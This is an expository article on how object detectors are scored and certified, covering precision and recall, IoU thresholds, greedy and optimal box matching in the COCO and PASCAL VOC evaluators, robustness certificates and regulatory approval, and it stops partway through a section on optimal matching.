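# Certifying Object Detectors by Greedy Box Matching and Precision–Recall Pass Marks

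## What an object detector outputs and what certifying one claims

An object detector is a program, now almost always a trained neural network, that is meant to find every object of certain kinds in an image and mark each one with a box. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and hospitals use them to mark suspicious spots on scans. A miss in uses like these can hurt someone, so manufacturers and regulators want evidence that a detector is good enough before it goes into service. Evaluators usually run the detector on images that people have already labelled, compare its boxes with the human ones, and require two scores, precision and recall, to reach a minimum. People often call a detector that reaches both minimums "certified". How much assurance certification gives depends on what the scores count and on what else has to be true.

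### Detections and ground truth

Before training starts, someone has to choose which classes of object the detector should find. Everything else is background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for people and dogs, which should treat trees, fences and frisbees as background and report none of them.

For each object it finds, the detector outputs a detection with three parts. The bounding box is an upright rectangle that fits closely around the object. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, note that boxes are the most common way to mark an object's location when evaluating general-purpose detectors, ahead of alternatives such as pixel-by-pixel outlines. The class label names the kind of object. The confidence score is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly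 the network favours that label. The score is not necessarily a probability, since far fewer than 90% of detections scored 0.9 may be correct.

An object detector discards most of its candidate boxes before it outputs a final list of detections. RetinaNet, one of the two detectors that Miller and colleagues analyzed, starts with 163,206 candidates for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The network scores each candidate for every class and drops those below a minimum score. It then removes duplicates by keeping only the higher-scoring box when two boxes with the same label overlap heavily. A pedestrian can be missed at several points in this process. The network may classify her as background, or it may discard a well-placed box in favor of a badly placed one with a higher score. These failures look alike in the output, because in each case no good box marks the pedestrian.

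An evaluation grades a detector's output by comparing it with the ground truth. To produce the ground truth, human annotators draw a box around each object of the chosen classes and label it. The evaluation takes these boxes and labels as correct, but they can be imprecise or wrong. *MIDRC-MetricTree*, a tool for choosing performance measures in medical imaging, treats some variation between human-drawn boxes as unavoidable and lists using several annotators, with arbitration afterwards, as best practice. Mistakes in the ground truth can also lower a good detector's score. If every annotator overlooked a cyclist in the shadows, the evaluation counts a correct detection of the cyclist as a false alarm.

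A test set is a collection of images with ground truth that developers keep apart from the training images, so that a detector cannot score well by memorizing the training images. For example, KITTI is a standard collection of driving scenes with labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors that resist tampering, used about 5,000 KITTI images for training and about 2,000 for testing.

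### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

Scoring begins by pairing detections with ground-truth objects. A detection can pair with an object if it has the right label and its box overlaps the ground-truth box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Each object can pair with only one detection. Most evaluations assign the pairs by greedy matching, which goes through the detections from most to least confident and never revises a pair. Three counts come out of this:

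- A true positive (TP) is a detection that has a partner.
- A false positive (FP) is a detection without one. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) includes here both boxes that overlap no object well enough and redundant boxes on an object that already has its partner.
- A false negative (FN) is a ground-truth object without a partner, in other words a miss.

A true negative would be a box that the detector rightly did not draw. An image has room for an enormous number of those, so evaluators seldom count them, and the two scores do without them:

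precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of ground-truth objects that the detector found.

Take a test set with ten pedestrians and a detector that outputs twelve pedestrian boxes. Eight boxes pair with eight different pedestrians. One of the remaining four is a second box on a pedestrian who already has a partner. Another sits on a ninth pedestrian but covers only her legs, so the overlap is too small. The last two are on a lamp post and a shop-window dummy. Nothing marks the tenth pedestrian. That makes 8 true positives, 4 false positives and 2 false negatives:

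precision = 8 / (8 + 4) = 0.67

recall = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80

The box on the legs counts as two errors, a false positive for the box and a false negative for the pedestrian it fails to match. If the evaluators had accepted a looser overlap, the same output would have scored 9/12 = 0.75 and 9/10 = 0.90.

A pass mark is the minimum precision or recall that a detector must reach on a given test set. With marks of 0.60 for precision and 0.75 for recall, this detector passes. Evaluators set both because either one alone is easy to satisfy. A detector that outputs a single, correct box has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.10 on this test set. A detector that covers the image with boxes can raise its recall even though nearly all of its detections are wrong.

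### Three things called certification

People call detectors "certified" in three different senses, and the terms precision and recall are used in more than one of them.

Passing a test set shows that the detector's measured score on those images, with a particular matching rule and confidence threshold, was at least the pass mark. It does not prove anything about the detector's performance on other images.

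A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image cannot alter the output by more than a stated amount. Researchers want these guarantees because an attacker can often ruin a network's output with changes too faint for people to notice. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) produced the first certificate for object detectors, using a method they called median smoothing. They added random noise to an image 2,000 times, ran an ordinary detector on each noisy copy, and took the median of each box coordinate as the output.

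A median is hard to shift. If σ is the strength of the noise and ε the size of the attacker's change (the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels), the median coordinate must stay between two percentiles of the noisy outputs, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives roughly the 7.5th and the 92.5th percentiles, plus a margin for sampling error. From these ranges they worked out the worst box an attacker could cause. They called a detection certifiably correct only if its label could not change and even that worst box overlapped the ground truth by more than 0.5. Two scores followed:

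certified recall = certifiably correct detections / ground-truth objects

certified precision = certifiably correct detections / the most detections that any permitted change could produce

These figures are lower bounds on performance under attack, and they are much lower than ordinary scores. On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, the detector YOLOv3 had an average precision (one number summarising precision over all recall levels) of 48.66%. Smoothing cut that to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4%. The guarantee is probably loose, since an actual attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%. Certification also takes 2,000 runs of the detector per image. The guarantee covers small changes to the photographs in the test set, but not new scenes or different weather.

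Progress since then has been modest. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounds the worst-case overlap for a detector that looks for a single runway, but leaves duplicate removal and standard YOLO detectors to future work. *LipSSD* surveys the field and concludes that formal verification does not yet scale to large detection models and datasets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an object-detection benchmark that still replaces the main part of YOLOv2, an old detector, with a much smaller network.

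The *LipSSD* experiments used a network whose internal layers cannot amplify small input changes, which is a weaker property than a certificate. On KITTI, under an attack on box positions, its mean average precision was 70.4%, while the ordinary version's fell to 27.5%. On unmodified images, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary version, at 76.8% against 79.8%.

Regulatory approval is an authority's decision to let a product onto the market or into service. An aircraft needs a type certificate, and its manufacturer typically gets one by documenting that the development process followed recognised standards. Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, concluded that the existing standard for flight software cannot apply to vision systems. Among other things, the standard requires engineers to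 trace every piece of code to a requirement, and it is hard to identify which part of a neural network detects the runway.

Medical regulators already consider test scores as part of a larger file. The contents of the US FDA's guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* list a "standalone" assessment of the device by itself alongside a clinical one. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology rules, gives the figures behind one clearance, for software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On 619 cases, its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 94.2%, which works out to 131 of 139 positive cases. These figures count whole cases, with no boxes to match. Because healthy X-rays can be counted as negatives, the software could also be scored on specificity, and it correctly left 90.8% of healthy cases unflagged.

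CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on evaluating computer vision systems, went out for formal comment in March 2026 in support of the EU's AI Act. It is not yet harmonised, so firms cannot yet rely on it to show compliance with the law. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) goes further for cars, proposing that an authority set precision and recall pass marks on its own challenge images and that vehicles prove they meet them. Passing the test set would then itself be the grounds for an official finding, so this is where it matters most what a pass means.

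### From a pass to fitness for use

To conclude that a detector is fit for use because it reached its pass marks, an authority needs seven further premises, though these could be divided more finely. The argument fails if any one of them is false. Some are quick to check, since anyone with the detector's raw output can rescore it under a different rule in an afternoon. Others need fresh data from the road, or a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

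1. A match means that the detector found the object well enough. The box on the pedestrian's legs was a miss or a hit depending on an overlap minimum that the evaluators chose, and that minimum need not reflect what a braking system has to know.

2. The matching rule counts correctly. *Sources of performance variability in deep learning-based polyp detection* treats the rule for settling rival claims to one object as a design decision in its own right; it hardly matters for bowel images, where two polyps seldom appear together, but on a crowded pavement two reasonable rules can draw different counts from the same boxes.

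3. The figures hold at the confidence threshold used in service, that is, the score below which the system discards a detection. Raising the threshold throws out correct detections along with false alarms, so a detector tested at 0.3 and run at 0.6 has a recall in service that nobody measured.

4. The marks are high enough for the harm at stake. A recall of 0.80 leaves one object in five unfound, whereas aviation, as Boniol and colleagues describe it, allows a function whose loss could seriously injure people to fail less than once in ten million flight hours; nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how often objects appear and whether misses come in runs.

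5. The test-set result carries over to use. Miller and colleagues found that the reasons why detectors miss objects differ significantly between benchmark photographs and images from robots at work, and Boniol and colleagues point out that most benchmarks exist to rank algorithms, with no explicit list of hazards to cover.

6. The score was earned by detecting. A developer can sometimes lift it with hedged predictions, which are extra low-confidence boxes or labels for the same object, output in case one of them matches.

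7. The totals hold for the objects that matter most. Recall gives a parked car in the distance the same weight as a child in the vehicle's path, and a good total can hide bad misses: *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* shows a medical case in which sensitivity is nearly perfect when counted over the points of a scan, although the algorithm missed entire lesions.

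## Intersection over union: when a box counts as finding an object

Lowering the minimum overlap raised both scores in the ten-pedestrian example, so anyone who treats a pass as evidence of safety needs to know how much overlap the test required and why.

### The formula

For a detection's box P and a ground-truth box G, intersection over union (IoU) is:

IoU = shared area / (area of P + area of G − shared area)

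The subtraction is needed because adding the two areas counts their overlap twice. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose a pedestrian's ground-truth box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. The detector draws a box of the same size, but 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 pixels too low. The boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300 pixels. The IoU is 2,700 / 5,300 = 0.51, just above the usual minimum of 0.5. Two boxes of equal size must share at least two thirds of their area to reach that minimum.

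Swapping the detection and the ground truth leaves the IoU unchanged. A detection with half the area of the pedestrian's box that lies entirely inside it has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a detection with twice the area that contains the whole box.

### Where the thresholds come from

The threshold of 0.5 comes from PASCAL VOC, a yearly object-recognition competition. Its organisers deliberately set the threshold low to allow for imprecise human-drawn boxes, for example around a person with outstretched arms. They also rescored the 2007 entries for cars at other thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised average precision by around 7.5%, but apart from one pair, the entries stayed in the same order at every threshold up to 0.5. That made 0.5 a reasonable choice for a competition, where only the order counts. A pass mark is an absolute level, so the choice of threshold can decide which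 detectors pass.

COCO rewards tighter boxes. It scores each detector at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. It also reports the scores at 0.50 and 0.75 separately. Benchmarks even differ about a box that lands exactly on the threshold. PASCAL VOC required an IoU above 0.5, whereas a copy of COCO's scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, counts an IoU equal to the threshold as a match. (COCO has a separate overlap rule for regions that annotators marked as crowds.)

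Driving benchmarks vary more widely. KITTI and Waymo's benchmark require 0.7 for vehicles, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Contour Errors*. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians to test detectors on TUMTraf, a set of recordings from an intersection near Munich. TUMTraf itself uses 0.1 for every class. These thresholds apply to three-dimensional boxes, which lose overlap faster than flat ones, so 0.3 is stricter here than it would be in a photograph. Still, "the detector found 90% of pedestrians" can mean very different things on different benchmarks.

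Small objects need an exception, because an error of a few pixels can turn a good detection of a tiny object into a miss. PASCAL VOC left such objects out of the score. The ImageNet challenge, a larger competition, had classes such as nails and ping-pong balls, and its organisers wanted to keep them in. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of an object of 10 by 10 pixels inside a detection of 20 by 20. The box is off by about 5 pixels in each direction, which is the average error of human annotators, yet its IoU is only 100 / 400 = 0.25. For an object w pixels wide and h pixels high, the challenge therefore used

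IoU threshold = min(0.5, w × h / ((w + 10) × (h + 10)))

The lower threshold for small objects lets a box extend 5 pixels beyond the object on every side. It applies only to objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels, which make up 5.5% of the objects in the challenge's validation set. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 high, the threshold is 0.375.

### How far a box can slip

Take a detection of exactly the right size, w pixels wide and h high, that sits d pixels too far to one side. The two boxes share (w − d) × h pixels and together cover (w + d) × h. The height cancels out:

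IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

Solving for d gives the largest shift that still reaches a threshold t:

d = w × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | Car 100 pixels wide | Pedestrian 10 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1/3 of the width | 33 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| 0.75 | 1/7 of the width | 14 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 0.95 | 1/39 of the width | 2.6 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

A box has less room for error when it is shifted both sideways and downwards. At a threshold of 0.5, it fails once it is off by more than 18% of its width and 18% of its height. For the distant pedestrian, even a 3.3-pixel shift is smaller than the annotators' average error, so a second annotator's box could easily fail to match the first one's.

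Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, measured how much such errors lower average precision over a whole benchmark. Borji treated COCO's ground-truth boxes as the output of a perfect detector, then shifted each one by one pixel in a random direction. Mean average precision over the ten thresholds fell by 23.8%, and a two-pixel shift lowered it by 41.6%. At the 0.5 threshold alone, the drops were only 3.8% and 13.1%.

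The one-pixel shift lowered the score most for small objects, because a shift of a given size reduces IoU more for a small box than for a large one. The score for objects under 32 by 32 pixels in area fell by 41.7%, compared with 1.7% for large objects. A 10-pixel square that slips diagonally by one pixel has an IoU of 0.68 and fails six of COCO's ten thresholds, while a 200-pixel square that slips by the same amount has an IoU of 0.98 and passes all ten.

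Borji repeated the test with the output of a real detector, Mask R-CNN. Shifting the boxes by one pixel lowered mean average precision by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% on small objects, but by only 1.5% at the 0.5 threshold. Making every box one pixel larger or smaller lowered the overall figure by about 4%. Borji concludes that average precision is overly sensitive to box placement. That is a fair criticism of COCO's average, where one-pixel errors that don't matter to a driver can make a detector fail. At 0.5, however, a pass is weak evidence that the boxes around large objects are in the right place.

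### Hard cases at a threshold of 0.5

A detection that covers exactly half of a pedestrian and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and COCO's code counts it as a match. A detection that contains the whole pedestrian but has 2.1 times her area has an IoU of 1 / 2.1 = 0.476, so the evaluators count the box as a false positive and the pedestrian as missed.

A braking system needs to know which space ahead is occupied and how far away it is. The planning software that receives the boxes can treat any part of a person outside them as empty space, as Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unaligned but Safe*. The first box leaves out half of the pedestrian. The distance can also be wrong if, for example, a camera system estimates it from the height of a person's box. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away and the box covers only her upper half, the system places her at 40 metres. If the box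 has 2.1 times her area and keeps her proportions, it is 1.45 times her height, and the system places her at about 14 metres.

Braking for someone 14 metres away when she is really 20 metres away may force the driver behind to brake hard, but that is much less serious than hitting her. Yet an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts the more dangerous box and rejects the safer one.

However, a box can miss much of an object and still cover the part that matters. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes a detector that marked only the rear end of a truck. The box can fail at an IoU threshold of 0.5, even though the rear end is the part that a car driving behind the truck has to avoid.

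### Other rules for a match

The nuScenes driving benchmark counts a detection if its centre lies within a set distance, commonly 2 metres, of the centre of the ground-truth box. Its designers chose this over IoU because a slight error in position can remove most of the overlap for objects with a small footprint. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating the Consequences of Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, argue that standard scores ignore which objects matter for driving, but they still match boxes by centre distance.

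Centre distance ignores the size and heading of the box. As Kaul and colleagues note, a predicted car box can be rotated 90 degrees from the true one and still have a centre distance of zero. A two-metre error is also large for a pedestrian, since it can place someone standing on the pavement in the lane.

The choice of rule can decide whether a detector passes. Kaul and colleagues scored the same 28,713 car boxes from nuScenes, produced by a program that tracks detections over time, under several rules. With an IoU of at least 0.5 required, 26,214 boxes were correct, giving a precision of 0.913 and a recall of 0.450. With a centre distance of at most 2 metres required, 27,534 were correct, giving a precision of 0.959 and a recall of 0.472. A pass mark of 0.95 for precision would fail the system under IoU and pass it under centre distance.

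Coverage is the share of the ground-truth box that the detection covers:

coverage = shared area / area of G

This ranks the two pedestrian boxes correctly, giving 0.5 to the half-covered person and 1 to the person inside the oversized box. But on its own it is easy to abuse, because a box the size of the whole image covers everyone in it.

Liao and colleagues therefore combine coverage with a condition on distance. In the camera's view, the detection should enclose the object. Seen from above, its nearest point and visible corners should be no farther from the vehicle than the object's. Averaging the resulting score with nuScenes's usual overall score gave a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate in simulated driving, compared with 0.806 for the usual overall score alone and 0.699 for mean average precision. The nuScenes scores match boxes by centre distance, so this is evidence against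 centre distance more than against IoU. The new score also stops rising once a box meets the conditions, so a snug box and a bloated one can score the same.

To get a finer measure, Liao and colleagues changed IoU itself. Their ego-centric IoU weights each point of the object by (distance to the object's centre / distance to that point)^α, where both distances are measured from the vehicle and α sets how strongly the measure favours nearer points. With α = 2 and a truck whose centre is 10 metres away, a point on the rear at 7 metres has a weight of 2.0, and a point at 13 metres has a weight of 0.6.

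In one of their tests, on TUMTraf, adding roadside sensors to a car's lidar (laser ranging) raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% under ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% under the weighted version. The extra sensors helped to find objects, but the resulting boxes tended to be slightly too far from the car. In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues added the weighted overlap to the training goal of SparseDrive, a system that both detects objects and plans a path. The average IoU of its boxes dropped slightly, from 43.97% to 43.51%, but its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%.

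Other researchers measure the distance from the vehicle to the object's nearest edge. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) proposed such a measure at Waymo in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, and found that it reflected the effect of detection errors on the vehicle's safety better than IoU did. Kaul and colleagues' contour error measures the gaps between each box's corners closest to the vehicle and the surface of the other box, and takes the largest.

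Kaul and colleagues found that 47% of the car matches and 75% of the pedestrian matches under their contour rule would fail at an IoU of 0.7. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the 0.7 threshold is meant for vehicles and is harsh on pedestrians. But the contour rule allowed a car's box to be off by up to 2.5 metres, a serious error for a car 10 metres ahead. They suggest tightening the limit to about 1 metre for objects within 10 metres, and accept that no single threshold is objectively correct. Any rule in metres also requires the positions of objects in space, so evaluators cannot apply it to ordinary photographs with flat boxes.

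### Enlarging the boxes

A vehicle can also compensate for badly placed boxes by enlarging every box before it plans a path. Schuster and colleagues proved how much enlargement is enough. If the IoU is at least t, multiplying the width and height of the detection by

k = (2 − t) / t

around its centre always produces a box that contains the whole object.

The proof starts from the part of the object that the detection covers, which must be at least a share t of the ground-truth box. In the worst case, this part has the object's full height but only a share t of its width, and lies against one side. If the object's width is 1, the covered part reaches t/2 from its own centre to either side, but has to reach 1 − t/2 to get to the object's far edge, so it must be enlarged by a factor of k = (1 − t/2)/(t/2). The detection contains the covered part, so enlarging the detection by the same factor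 is also enough.

At a threshold of 0.5, k is 3, so the half-covered pedestrian's box grows from 20 pixels wide and 100 high to 60 wide and 300 high. A vehicle that treated so much space as occupied would often find no way through traffic. In practice, boxes usually need far less enlargement. Schuster and colleagues ran a small detector, YOLOv5s, on images of cars from a driving simulator. Among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, the most that any box had to be widened to cover its car was a factor of 2.26, and the average was 1.08. At a threshold of 0.9, the proven factor was 1.22 and the largest measured factor was 1.13.

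The planner's safety margin of half a metre on each side of every car lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87, because the guarantee has to hold for the longest car standing across the road. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, proposed taking the factor from the training images. That gives smaller boxes, but the vehicle may meet an object that needs more enlargement than any in training. Neither method helps when the detector draws no box at all for a pedestrian.

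### The case for keeping IoU

Evaluators need only two flat boxes to compute IoU, so they can use it on any labelled photograph or scan without knowing the camera's position or the distance to anything. IoU falls when a box is too large, so a developer cannot raise the score by drawing enormous boxes. Evaluators can also compare results with those of almost two decades of earlier detectors.

Bad boxes rarely pass a high IoU threshold. In Kaul and colleagues' data, at most 0.1% of car and pedestrian matches reached an IoU of 0.7 but failed the contour rule, though 5.1% of truck matches did. Scores based on counts of hits and misses may also be better than their critics suggest. Hoss cites a study in which such counts predicted driving performance better than measures that depend on the planning software did.

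Most of these arguments favour IoU with a threshold above 0.5, and the enlargement formula gives a principled way to choose it. If a vehicle enlarges every box by a factor k, the boxes need an IoU of at least 2 / (1 + k), or 0.8 when k is 1.5. That is reasonable for nearby objects, but for a pedestrian 10 pixels wide it allows a shift of only 1.1 pixels, and human annotators cannot place the ground truth that precisely. Evaluators would do better to test distant pedestrians for coverage, with a limit on box size.

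## Greedy matching: how boxes are paired with labelled objects

After setting a minimum IoU, evaluators still need a rule for pairing detections with objects. In a crowd, one box can overlap two people well enough to count for either, and several boxes can overlap the same person.

### COCO's evaluator, step by step

Piotr Dollar and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote COCO's evaluator in 2015, and many later tools imitate it. The program works like this:

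1. It groups detections and ground-truth objects by image and class. Nothing in one group can pair with anything in another.
2. Within each group, it sorts the detections from most to least confident and keeps the top 100.
3. It takes the most confident detection, looks at the objects that have no partner yet, and picks the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU reaches the threshold, the two become a pair. The program then moves on to the next detection and never goes back.
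4. It adds up the hits and false alarms for each class over all images, and works out precision and recall from the totals.

The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, so an object can be matched to one detection at 0.50 and a different one at 0.75. If two detections have the same confidence, the one that appears earlier in the developer's file is processed first. According to a comment in the code, other ways of sorting give slightly different results.

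The code applies the limit of 100 detections to each class in each image, although another comment and the documentation of Detectron2, a detection toolkit from Facebook, describe it as a maximum per image. With COCO's 80 classes, one image can contribute up to 8,000 detections. But in a photograph with 150 labelled pedestrians, recall for pedestrians cannot exceed 100/150 = 0.67.

A true per-image limit applies to all classes together, so a confident box on a parked car can displace a low-confidence one on a pedestrian. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) traced an unwanted link between the scores of different classes to such a limit, which is 300 by default on LVIS, a benchmark with about 1,200 classes. Raising it to 5,000 made the output files 15 times larger, so the paper recommends limiting detections per class over the whole test set instead. Developers can also exploit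 a per-image limit to raise their scores.

### Crowds, ignored objects and size ranges

Annotators sometimes draw a single region around a group of people they cannot separate and mark it as a crowd. COCO's evaluator does not count this region as an object to find, so failing to detect people inside it does not count as a miss. Any number of detections can pair with the region, and the evaluator leaves them all out of the score. A detection pairs with a crowd region only if no unmatched ordinary object overlaps the detection enough. For crowds, the overlap is the share of the detection's area that lies inside the region.

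The code also reads a separate "ignore" mark on each object, but the next line overwrites it with the crowd mark. An evaluator who marks some boxes "ignore" and expects COCO's program to skip them will get the wrong score.

COCO reports separate scores for small objects (up to 32 × 32 pixels in area), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones. For each range, the program runs the matching again, ignoring objects outside the range and any detections outside it that remain unpaired. Suppose an object measures 30 by 30 pixels and a 35-by-35 box contains it. The IoU is 900 / 1,225 = 0.73, so the box is a true positive among small objects, although the box is medium-sized. If the same box were on an empty patch of road, it would be a false positive in the medium range and would not affect the score for small objects.

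Because the program gives ordinary objects priority over ignored ones, a box can also pair with different people in different size ranges. A person just under the size limit can therefore count as a miss in the overall score but a hit in the score for small objects.

### A right box with the wrong label

If a detector draws a perfect box around a cyclist but labels it "pedestrian", the wrong label produces two errors. The box goes into the pedestrian group, where it matches nothing and becomes a false positive. The cyclist group contains no detection, so the cyclist is a miss.

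Hoss notes that a tester could instead count such a detection as a true positive with the wrong class. The better choice depends on what the system does with the label. A car should brake for either a cyclist or a pedestrian, so counting two errors overstates the problem for emergency braking. Software that predicts where people will be in three seconds needs the correct label, because cyclists move faster than pedestrians.

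COCO's evaluator has a setting that ignores labels, and Voxel51's FiftyOne, a tool for inspecting image datasets, can also match across classes. Doing so can create errors of its own. If the cyclist has two boxes, "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9 and "cyclist" with 0.8, matching within classes pairs the cyclist with the correct box and counts the other as a false alarm. Matching across classes pairs the cyclist with the more confident "pedestrian" box and leaves the correctly labelled box unmatched.

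### Two objects and two boxes

Take two objects of the same class, both 10 units wide and equally tall. Object A starts at 0 and object B at 5, so they overlap by half. The detector outputs two boxes of the same size: d1 starts at 2.4 and d2 at −2. The formula for sideways shifts, (w − d) / (w + d), gives these IoUs:

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 7.6 / 12.4 = 0.613 | 7.4 / 12.6 = 0.587 |
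| d2 | 8 / 12 = 0.667 | 3 / 17 = 0.176 |

At a threshold of 0.5, d1 could pair with either object, but d2 can pair only with A.

If d1 is more confident, COCO's program pairs it with A, because its overlap with A (0.613) is slightly higher than its overlap with B (0.587). d2 is then left unmatched, because A is taken and B is too far away. That makes one true positive, one false positive and one miss, so precision and recall are both 0.5. If d2 is more confident, it pairs with A and d1 pairs with B, so precision and recall are both 1, even though the boxes are the same. Optimal matching pairs d2 with A and d1 with B whatever the confidences are.

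PASCAL VOC's rule gives a third result. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes assigning detections to objects in order of decreasing confidence, with five detections of one object counting as one correct detection and four false positives. That description would also fit COCO's program, but PASCAL's code, which Detectron2 reproduces, works differently. It first finds the object that overlaps the detection most, and only then checks whether that object is already matched. If it is, the detection is a false positive, even if another suitable object is free. Both d1 and d2 overlap A most, so whichever is processed second is a false positive.

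| Rule | d1 more confident | d2 more confident |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (greedy, best free object) | 1 of 2 found | 2 of 2 found |
| PASCAL VOC (greedy, best object overall) | 1 of 2 found | 1 of 2 found |
| Optimal | 2 of 2 found | 2 of 2 found |

Like COCO, the ImageNet challenge paired each box with the unmatched object that had the highest IoU among those whose threshold the box met. The thresholds were lower for small objects, so a box could pair with a tiny object at an IoU of 0.3 even if its IoU with a larger neighbour was 0.45, which was too low for the larger object.

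PASCAL also treats objects that annotators marked "difficult" differently from how COCO treats crowds. If a detection overlaps a difficult object more than any other object, PASCAL leaves it out of the score, even when it also overlaps an ordinary object enough to match it.

With the same threshold and no ignored objects, COCO's rule matches every object that PASCAL's rule matches. If an object is a detection's best match, then once COCO's rule has processed that detection, the object is matched either to it or to an earlier one. So COCO's precision and recall are never lower than PASCAL's on the same boxes.

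The choice of matching rule can decide whether a detector passes. In a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 might stand in 50 pairs like A and B, and a detector might find 760 of the other 900. PASCAL's rule adds 50 hits from the pairs, for a recall of 0.81. Optimal matching adds 100, for 0.86. COCO's rule adds 75 if d1 is the more confident box in half of the pairs, for 0.835. With a pass mark of 0.85, the detector passes only under optimal matching.

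### Why evaluators use greedy matching anyway

An evaluator usually wants precision and recall at many confidence thresholds, because the threshold used in service may not be settled yet. Greedy matching provides all of them in one pass. Since it never revises a pair, a detection with a confidence of 0.3 cannot affect the result for one with 0.9. To get the result at a threshold of 0.6, the evaluator cuts off the sorted list at 0.6. COCO's code does the same for its limits on the number of detections, matching the top 100 once and then reading off the results for the top 1 and the top 10.

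Unlike greedy matching, optimal matching can change existing pairs when the confidence threshold drops. Suppose one pedestrian has two boxes, one with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, the other with confidence 0.3 and IoU 0.8. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, only the first box remains, and it is a hit. At 0.2, matching for the greatest total IoU pairs the pedestrian with the second box, and the detector's most confident box becomes a false alarm. The evaluator would therefore have to redo the matching at every threshold.

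COCO's greedy matching always finds at least half as many pairs as the largest possible set contains. When it finishes, no unpaired detection overlaps an unpaired object enough to match, because the object would have been free when the detection's turn came and the detection would have been paired. Every pair in the largest set must therefore contain a detection or an object that greedy matching also used. Each greedy pair has two members, and each member can belong to only one pair in the largest set, so the largest set has at most twice as many pairs as greedy matching finds.

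The two-object example reaches this limit, with one pair instead of two. A test set would come close to it only if nearly all of its objects were in similar conflicts. PASCAL's rule has no such guarantee. With objects at −3, 0 and 3 and boxes at −1.4, 0 and 1.4, all 10 wide, every box overlaps the middle object most. PASCAL's rule therefore matches only one of the three objects, although each could have its own box.

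### When the choice cannot matter

Some systems label every pixel of an image, so their regions never overlap. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) proves that requiring an IoU above 0.5 then leaves only one possible pairing. A region that has an IoU above 0.5 with an object covers more than half of it, and two regions that don't overlap can't both do that. By the same argument, one region can't match two objects. Greedy and optimal matching therefore give identical results.

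Detected boxes can overlap, so several may exceed 0.5 IoU with the same object. But if the labelled boxes in an image don't overlap one another, each detection can exceed 0.5 with at most one of them, and every matching rule finds the same number of objects. The choice of rule therefore affects the totals only where labelled boxes of the same class overlap, mostly in queues, groups of pedestrians and rows of parked cars. If two equal-sized boxes overlap even slightly, one detection spanning both can exceed 0.5 with each.

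*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) reports that computer-vision researchers most often use greedy matching by confidence, while biomedical researchers often avoid ambiguous matches by requiring non-overlapping outputs and an IoU above 0.5. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), the recommendations of more than 70 experts in biomedical imaging and related fields, endorses the 0.5 rule when outputs cannot overlap and have no confidence scores. An ordinary pedestrian detector meets neither condition.

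### The case for optimal matching, and its defects

Most evaluators who want an optimal matching use the Hungarian algorithm, also called Munkres' algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the best total score. They have to choose which score to use. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) scores each pair on both position and label, and criticizes greedy matching for ordering detections by label confidence alone. *HOTA*, a measure for systems that track objects through video, prioritizes the number of true positives, then how consistently the system follows each object, and then overlap.

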